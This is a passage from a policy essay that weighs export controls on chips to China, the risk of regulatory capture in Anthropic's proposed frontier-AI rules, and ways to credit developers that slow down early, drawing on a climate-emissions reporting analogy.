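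Chip controls would encourage China to slow down only if Washington offered to relax them in return. Countries outside Nordhaus's climate club can escape its tariff by joining, but Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". One defence of this position is that Washington can't take back chips it has already sold if China later breaks its promise. But if the controls stay in place whatever China does, they reduce what the United States loses by slowing down but give China no reason to slow down too.

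### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulators serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Sacks says Amodei's plan would cause this by imposing fixed costs on small developers. He particularly objects to the threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the computing power of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he conceded that some of Anthropic's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but thought its bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

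Sacks's worry is reasonable. If the computing power a startup can afford doubles every year, a startup that now trains models with 10^24 operations will pass the threshold in less than four years. But the June draft bill covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the framework Anthropic published that month has a similar test. An article in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. A revenue test would exempt most startups however much computing power they used, so it matters more than the computing threshold Sacks criticises.

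Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has a different objection. He thinks Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's proposal to let states adopt stronger rules than Washington's partly answers this, since no single regulator could then weaken all the rules. But it wouldn't restrain an official who unfairly blocked a rival's model, and it could leave small companies having to follow many sets of rules.

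Another critic wrote on X that Anthropic had missed its own schedule and now wanted a law to make its competitors wait while it caught up. An equal wait would preserve the gaps between companies, so it wouldn't help Anthropic catch up. If Anthropic were ahead, the wait would help it keep its lead, which is a better reason for suspicion.

Capture can also produce rules that are too easy on the companies that wrote them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that developers would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because regulators can't reliably tell which models will be dangerous. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but notes that Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, its own October draft, which would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models.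 In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's proposed framework, which gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring risk or setting thresholds.

The evidence for this second kind of capture is stronger. The companies have repeatedly proposed to exempt small developers, but when Anthropic put its ideas into a bill, it asked for much weaker powers than Amodei described six weeks later. He has since promised to make the stronger version a top priority. Bullock suggests that an easy test would be to write that version as a bill and see whether Anthropic supports it.

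Congress could also make the rules harder for companies to weaken in practice. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no developer could choose the most lenient one. That would remove one way to game an audit, as long as developers don't control the ratings.

### Credit for early action

A developer that slows down early may put itself at a disadvantage if a common rule follows. Suppose A and B each use ten units of computing power to train frontier models, and A voluntarily cuts its use to eight. A law then orders every developer to cut its current use by a quarter. A could then use at most six units and B 7.5. Any developer that expected such a law would have a reason to keep its use high until the law took effect.

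Congress could avoid this by measuring everyone's cut from a date before A's first step, so that each could use 7.5 units. A would get no reward, but its restraint would count towards what the law required. This would still favour incumbents over newcomers, who have no earlier use to measure, so the law would need a separate allowance for newcomers.

Credit in the form of a shorter wait is harder to justify. If Congress counted Anthropic's six-week delay towards a 90-day waiting period, Anthropic would wait only 48 days for its next model and recover the time it gave up. But the waiting period exists so that people can study each new model, and they learn nothing from a delay in 2026 about a model that Anthropic finishes in 2027.

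Credit given in money avoids this problem. A developer that held back early could pay a smaller share of the cost of a common safety programme. The rivals that carried on at the time could make up the difference, since they probably gained customers from its restraint. The credit shouldn't change what a company founded later pays. Such a company had no chance to earn credit, so charging it more would reward incumbents.

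The promise would encourage a developer to go first only if it were made beforehand. If a developer expected a $2 billion credit if a law passed, and thought the law was 30 percent likely, the promise would be worth $600 million to it. That would reduce the payment needed in the first example from $2.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

Companies could easily claim credit for restraint they never showed. In the 1990s the US government set up a register where electricity companies could report their own cuts in greenhouse gases, and some hoped their reports would earn them credit under a future climate law. Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon found in 2011 that participating companies reported reductions while their total emissions rose. The companies had reported only the projects that went well. An AI developer could likewise report the model it delayed and leave out the one it sped up. If it wants credit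 later, it should let outside evaluators record all its training plans before it changes any.
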